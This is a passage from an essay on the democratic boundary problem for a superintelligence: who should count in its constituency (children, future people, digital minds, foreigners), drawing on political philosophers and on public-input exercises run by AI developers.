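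Michael Walzer objects that some cultures and religions can survive only if they keep a degree of separation, which sovereign states help them do. Whether this applies to the AI depends on its instructions. It could impose uniformity faster than any empire if the constituency told it to enforce one marriage law everywhere, but if told to protect separate ways of life, it might do so better than states have, for instance by keeping loggers away from an uncontacted tribe. However, a small country can defend its customs with its own laws and police, whereas under the AI it would keep them only while the majority allowed it.

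The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom Song discusses, answers such worries by arguing that a world state could be highly decentralised. Local and national bodies could keep much of their autonomy, and countries could even keep their armies, as long as they had a common procedure for responding to threats. Decentralisation would meet much of Walzer's objection in a world run by people, but less of it in a world with a superintelligence, because national armies could not stop the superintelligence from overriding the local bodies.

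### Borders that coerce outsiders

Abizadeh applied the all-subjected principle to borders in 2008 and argued that the present system has a fault of its own. As Song summarises the argument, coercion undermines people's autonomy by making them serve someone else's will. A state's border laws threaten force against foreigners as well as citizens, even those foreigners who never go near the border, so citizens have no right to settle those laws by themselves. Abizadeh concludes that states must justify their borders to people on both sides through shared democratic institutions, but not that borders must disappear.

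Miller replies that border controls limit people's freedom without coercing them, because they close one option and leave others open. This reply depends on there being other options. Someone whom Switzerland turns away may be able to live in another country, but under a singleton there would be no other jurisdiction to live in.

*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* raises a different difficulty. Democratic laws have a special authority because citizens make them as equals. If controlling its own border meant that a state denied billions of foreigners equal standing, its laws would lose that authority, and its citizens would have no general duty to obey even laws unrelated to foreigners. Nearly all existing democracies control their borders without asking foreigners, so Abizadeh's argument seems to prove too much.

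Anyone who still accepts the argument has a good reason to prefer a constituency of everyone alive, because no living person would be a foreigner to it. A worldwide vote might leave the border between the United States and Mexico as it is, but Mexicans would have had the same part in the decision as Americans. Anyone excluded would lose this advantage, as children would if designers counted only adults. Unlike most of the foreigners Abizadeh has in mind, those children could not expect to vote elsewhere.

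### People who cannot avoid each other

Jeremy Waldron's *The Principle of Proximity* (2011) offers another reason to include everybody. Waldron thinks people should form a political community with those who live near them, especially those they would otherwise fight, and not, as many people assume, with those who already share a culture or trust each other. Neighbours quarrel often and about many things, so people need common laws most with their neighbours. The principle comes from Thomas Hobbes and from Kant, who wrote of people "unavoidably side by side".

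This would help designers answer the complaint that humanity lacks the solidarity of a good state. Waldron thinks people don't need to like each other before they set up a common authority, and that those who might fight need one most. A superintelligence could make everyone unavoidable to everyone else, because an instruction from Brazil could change life in Mongolia.

*Putting proximity in its place* (2020) objects that proximity is a matter of degree, so it cannot tell anyone where to divide the world into separate peoples. That is a serious problem for a theory of state borders but a smaller one for designers who don't want to divide the world at all. Their difficulty is that Brazilians and Mongolians may have nothing to quarrel about except the AI. Waldron's reasoning supports a joint decision about what the AI does to both of them, but it gives them no reason to decide together about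 each other's schools or water supply. It also helps little with future people, since nobody alive today has to live beside someone born in 2300.

### Separate communities under one AI

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. Political philosophers have developed similar ideas in work that isn't about AI. In 1974 Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people could found very different communities and anyone could leave. In 2003 Chandran Kukathas compared a free society to an archipelago, where groups may live in ways that others dislike as long as their members are free to go.

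A superintelligence could make the freedom to leave much more useful. A state may let people leave, but no other state has to let them in. The AI could set aside land for new communities, pay for people to move, and make sure somewhere would accept them. The subsistence farmer might then have as good a chance of leaving as the engineer.

Separate communities would also let people compare rules again. One might let people vote at sixteen, another might give children proxies from birth, and a third might give digital minds equal votes. Each of these rules could be a convention. People would have good reason to tolerate their own community's rule if they could see how the others worked and move elsewhere.

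But they would still need something to enforce their right to move. Nozick's framework has a central authority that settles disputes between communities, prevents attacks and protects the right to leave. He also thought children would have to learn what other communities were like. Kukathas was much warier of letting a central power supervise how groups treat their members. If a superintelligence were that central power, its constituency would decide how far the supervision went.

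The choice of who is on the main list would therefore still matter. Its members would have to decide whether a ten-year-old could leave a religious community against the parents' wishes, or whether a digital mind could leave an owner who regarded it as property. The communities could not settle these questions themselves, because the right to leave is supposed to protect people from their own communities. If the list were narrow, its members might deny that right to the beings they had excluded.

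Some instructions would also affect every community at once. If the constituency told the AI to dim sunlight to cool the planet, nobody could move somewhere unaffected. People could leave any one community, but not the authority that guaranteed their freedom to move. If the constituency later told the AI to close the borders between communities, no outside state could take in those who got across, as West Germany took in East Germans.

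## Treating the boundary as provisional

People who cannot leave a jurisdiction can sometimes still change who controls it. This suggests a compromise in which designers could start a superintelligence's constituency with a conventional list, such as everyone alive, provided that the people on it could not make their own membership permanent. A group wrongly left off could then hope to join later. But the AI would have to avoid doing anything in the meantime that made joining pointless. If it deleted every digital mind in 2050, a decision in 2060 to give digital minds the vote would come too late to help them.

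### Why a boundary should stay open to challenge

One argument for keeping a boundary open appeals to truth more than fairness. Festenstein (2021), in *The pragmatist demos and the boundary problem*, starts from a defence of democracy by the philosophers Cheryl Misak and Robert Talisse, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who sincerely believes something takes it to be true.
2. A true belief is one that would stand up to all the relevant experience and argument.
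3. So sincere believers should test their beliefs against as wide a range of other people's experience as they can.
4. They can do this properly only where people can challenge one another as equals, which requires a democracy.

Misak concludes that people who dismiss others' experience because of their sex or skin colour are using a very bad method for finding the truth. Festenstein sees no reason for this criticism to stop at a country's border, since foreigners may also know something that citizens have missed. Every limit on membership therefore faces what Festenstein calls a "permanent challenge". There can still be good reasons for having separate democracies, so this challenge doesn't require a single world democracy.

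Someone might answer that a diverse country with a free press can learn from foreigners without giving them votes. Festenstein replies that some countries may be diverse enough for this, but not every possible boundary would enclose one. And if people without votes could challenge voters as effectively as citizens can, the argument would no longer show why anyone needs a vote. That is a problem for Misak and Talisse, but it does not prove that outsiders should vote. One could instead conclude that the search for truth requires free speech, and that the right to vote needs a different defence.

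Festenstein leaves future generations and nonhumans for later work. The argument seems to apply best to digital minds, which could report experiences that no human has had. It applies less well to people not yet born, who can't report any. A superintelligence might predict what they would say, but voters would then rely on the AI's account of the people they had left out.

Other theorists reach a similar view by thinking about what a people is. Ochoa Espejo, in *The Time of Popular Sovereignty*, treats a people as an ongoing process. According to Miller, Näsström argued in a 2011 article that groups with opposing interests settle boundaries through political struggle. She welcomes new claims from those left out. Miller adds that philosophers who think the demos should in principle include everyone usually admit that this can't be done in practice, so they end up with much the same view.

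Constant revision would still cause the instability that worries Miller. Suppose the AI's constituency begins a thirty-year project to restore the world's fisheries, and each revision of the list brings a 10 per cent chance that the new electorate will cancel it. The project has about a 4 per cent chance of surviving thirty yearly revisions, but about a 73 per cent chance of surviving three revisions ten years apart. But someone wrongly left off the list might then have to wait ten years to join.

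Designers could let people make claims at any time but change the list only on fixed dates. The United States similarly redistributes seats in the House of Representatives among the states every ten years, after each census. States that grow quickly between censuses have to wait, and Congress can work on other business. A timetable would answer much of Miller's worry, but somebody would still have to judge the claims.

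### Letting the living choose a wider group

Under the two-step remedy proposed for coherent extrapolated volition, the living would decide once who counts as human. The AI would then follow the extrapolated wishes of everyone in that class, including people who were not alive at the start. A baby born a minute after the cutoff could then count in full, and a government would gain less by paying its supporters to have children.

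Critics reply that the living could choose this under ordinary CEV anyway. Building it in matters only if they would not have chosen it, and people that selfish would probably spoil the outcome in many other ways. A faction that disliked the procedure might also try to seize control before designers could fix it in place. Supporters answer that people have less reason to manipulate the list if they know in advance that the AI will use a wider one.

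The main objection is that the choice of the wider group still depends on who makes it. In the earlier example of a hundred people, the older electorate voted to keep the young out, while the full electorate voted to let them in. If reflection did not change anyone's mind, this procedure would give the young a say only if the starting list already included them. Designers could test for the problem by having the AI start from several lists. If they all led to the same wider group, the choice of starting list would hardly matter, but that result is not guaranteed.

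Designers could instead let the list grow or shrink as its members' considered wishes changed. But a majority could then remove a minority it disliked. A rule allowing only additions would prevent this, but it would also make a mistaken admission permanent. If the members admitted digital minds that then copied themselves a billion times, the original members could never vote them out.

### A hearing without a vote

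A group could influence a decision without joining the list. Miller thinks most people with interests at stake are like job applicants, who can demand fair consideration but can't demand a part in the decision. In some cases they should also have a chance to put their case directly, and in fewer cases they should belong to the deciding body.

A superintelligence could make hearings much more useful. Before a vote on farming, it could show every voter what life is like for a factory-farmed chicken, as far as anyone can know. It could also make the strongest case on behalf of people who will live in 2300. Hearings would also reduce the problem of copying, because a trillion identical digital minds with one argument would need only one hearing.

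But people who get a hearing still depend on the voters' goodwill. In 1866 John Stuart Mill presented Parliament with a petition for women's suffrage signed by about 1,500 women. The next year MPs voted 196 to 73 against giving women the vote, and women did not win it in parliamentary elections until 1918. Festenstein likewise doubts that a challenge from someone without a vote is as forceful as one from a fellow citizen.

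Designers could strengthen a hearing by adding a power to delay. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but usually can't block them for good. Trustees for future people could have a similar power over the AI's instructions. A delay would give voters time to reconsider, which could protect the unborn from a hasty mistake, but it wouldn't protect them from a majority that understood the harm and was willing to cause it.

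### Limits on what the constituency may decide

If voters might not show goodwill, designers could put some decisions out of their reach. In discussing scope, Miller points out that fishermen should obviously have a voice in allocating fishing quotas, but that this does not settle whether the decision should be local, regional or national. Designers could apply this idea by leaving schools and water supplies to existing governments and letting the worldwide constituency decide only what affects everyone. They could also forbid that constituency to strip anyone of basic rights.

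Another kind of limit is an expiry date. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest that a public decision could bind an AI company for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, applies a similar idea to the documents, often called constitutions, that set out how AI models should behave. A randomly selected council of 100 Americans would choose three constitutions, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The choice would last two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

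Frazier's plan makes the decisions provisional but not the constituency. Every council would be American, even though Frazier expects many other organisations to prefer models that meet the same standard, and some of their users would presumably live abroad. A Kenyan who disliked the chosen constitutions would have to wait for the next council and could never serve on it. An expiry date can also come too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as the extinction of a species under a two-year instruction.

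The main objection to limits is that someone has to set them. This is a serious difficulty, but states have lived with it. In 1948 and 1949, a council of 65 delegates chosen by the West German state parliaments drafted a constitution whose protection of human dignity cannot be amended. The state parliaments approved it without a referendum. Few Germans now think this makes the protection illegitimate, partly because it stops majorities from doing something terrible and lets them decide nearly everything else. But if it had worked out badly, Germans could have replaced the whole constitution, whereas a superintelligence might enforce its designers' limits forever.

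Some limits therefore need a much stronger defence than others. A rule that every instruction must come up for renewal after twenty years leaves most questions to later voters, whereas a permanent ban on settling other planets takes one of the largest questions away from them. Designers who want a provisional boundary have good reason to prefer limits that keep questions open, along with a few protections against the worst abuses.

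### Acting only where the lists agree

Designers who could not choose between several defensible lists could have the AI consult the people on each list and act only where the results matched. The table shows invented results. It uses the earlier figures of 5.7 billion adults and 2.5 billion children, with proxies for the children. The trustees for future people have as many votes as all living people, and digital minds have half as many. The percentages show support for each proposal, and a majority decides.

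| Who counts | Stop a lethal pandemic? | Ban digital minds for ever? | Divide the resources of space permanently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living adults | Yes (95%) | Yes (58%) | Yes (54%) |
| All living humans | Yes (95%) | Yes (56%) | No (48%) |
| All living humans and future people | Yes (97%) | No (48%) | No (29%) |
| All living humans, future people and digital minds | Yes (96%) | No (39%) | No (31%) |

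Under all four lists, humanity wants the AI to stop the pandemic, so the AI could act without anyone first settling who belongs to humanity. The results for the other two proposals depend on which list is used. For example, the children's proxies split evenly on the ban, and the trustees for future people oppose it by 60 per cent to 40, which is enough to reverse the result among the living.

The test resembles unanimity, a principle from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a joint decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to AI. If everyone prefers one available outcome to another, the system should not select the one they all like less. If each list counts as a single voter, an AI that let the pandemic spread would violate unanimity. But the agreement test also requires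 the AI to do nothing when the lists disagree. That requirement is not part of unanimity and is much harder to justify.

Inaction can settle a question as firmly as action. If the AI does not ban digital minds, companies may create billions of them, and a later ban could require killing them. If it does not divide the resources of space, whoever launches the most rockets may take them. The test therefore favours people who gain when the AI does not act, much as a very high voting threshold does.

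A temporary measure might sometimes win agreement where a permanent one could not. The groups on all four lists might accept a ten-year pause on creating digital minds, or a rule that nobody may yet claim more than a small part of the solar system. Even in the pandemic, groups that all wanted to stop the disease might still disagree about compulsory vaccination.

Someone also has to decide which lists are plausible enough to include. Adding a list can never increase the number of proposals that pass under every list, so a developer could block almost anything by adding a list of dukes. Still, disputes about which lists to consult should be easier to settle than disputes about which single list to use. An advocate for children and an advocate for adults-only voting can both have their lists included, though the AI then does less.

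### How AI developers have chosen the public

Developers already ask the public much smaller questions about how AI should behave, and each time someone has to decide which public to ask. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which reports Anthropic's earlier experiment with public principles, says that developers should define the relevant public explicitly so that they do not tacitly assume it is everyone. The experiment used a representative sample of adults in the United States.

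Later exercises drew on different publics. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked possible chatbot answers, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum on AI agents held with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants read briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews its model Claude conducted with users about their hopes and fears. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed the American public, including people who did not use AI.

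| Exercise | Date | Number of people | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rankings | Published August 2025 | About 1,000 | People in 19 countries who could read English; about a third lived in the United States |
| Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab forum | November 2025 | 503 | Representative samples from the United States and India |
| Anthropic interviews | December 2025 | 80,508 | Anyone with a Claude.ai account; people in 159 countries took part |
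| Anthropic survey | November and December 2025 | 51,993 | US residents aged 16 and over, from the polling company YouGov's online panel |

Anthropic's interviews reached the most countries, but the people interviewed were far from representative of humanity. About 29 per cent were in North America and about 2.5 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than three times North America's population. Anthropic acknowledges that its users are probably more enthusiastic about new technology than most people. The Stanford samples were designed to represent whole countries, but they covered only two.

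Even the survey of Americans used a different boundary from American elections, because it included sixteen-year-olds and residents of Puerto Rico, neither of whom can vote for president. Nobody needed to object, because the survey did not bind anyone. The same choice would matter a great deal if the answers became permanent instructions to a superintelligence.

The organisers also chose the questions. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build agents at all. OpenAI selected the prompts that its participants saw, and its staff then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, defer or set aside. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small and biased by the requirement to read English.

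Ovadya and colleagues rate such exercises from 0 to 5 by how much power a company gives up. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 the public informs the decision, and at level 2 the public's decision stands unless the company rejects it under rules set in advance. At level 3 the public's decision is binding, and at level 4 certain events automatically start a new public process. At level 5 a democratic system also decides when and how to hold these processes. They place Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's public forums at level 1, and the later exercises seem to belong there too.

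A higher rating would not by itself settle who takes part. In the framework, a public process starts with a question and a "constituent population", so someone must supply both. A level 5 system might let people later revise who belongs to that population, which would make the boundary provisional.

Bachmann and colleagues come closer to the question of who decides. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which often includes the public, and think some stakeholders may deserve more weight than others. They want people to set those weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, so that developers cannot use technical arguments to override the public. But they leave open exactly who the stakeholders are, and someone would have to choose the council's members before it could set any weights.

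They also leave the developer out of the stakeholders, because it has a special role and ultimately decides how the system works. This fairly describes AI companies today, but that much control would be a serious weakness in a provisional constituency. If only the developer could revise the list, it could change who votes whenever it disliked a result. In Anthropic's survey, 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent for independent experts.
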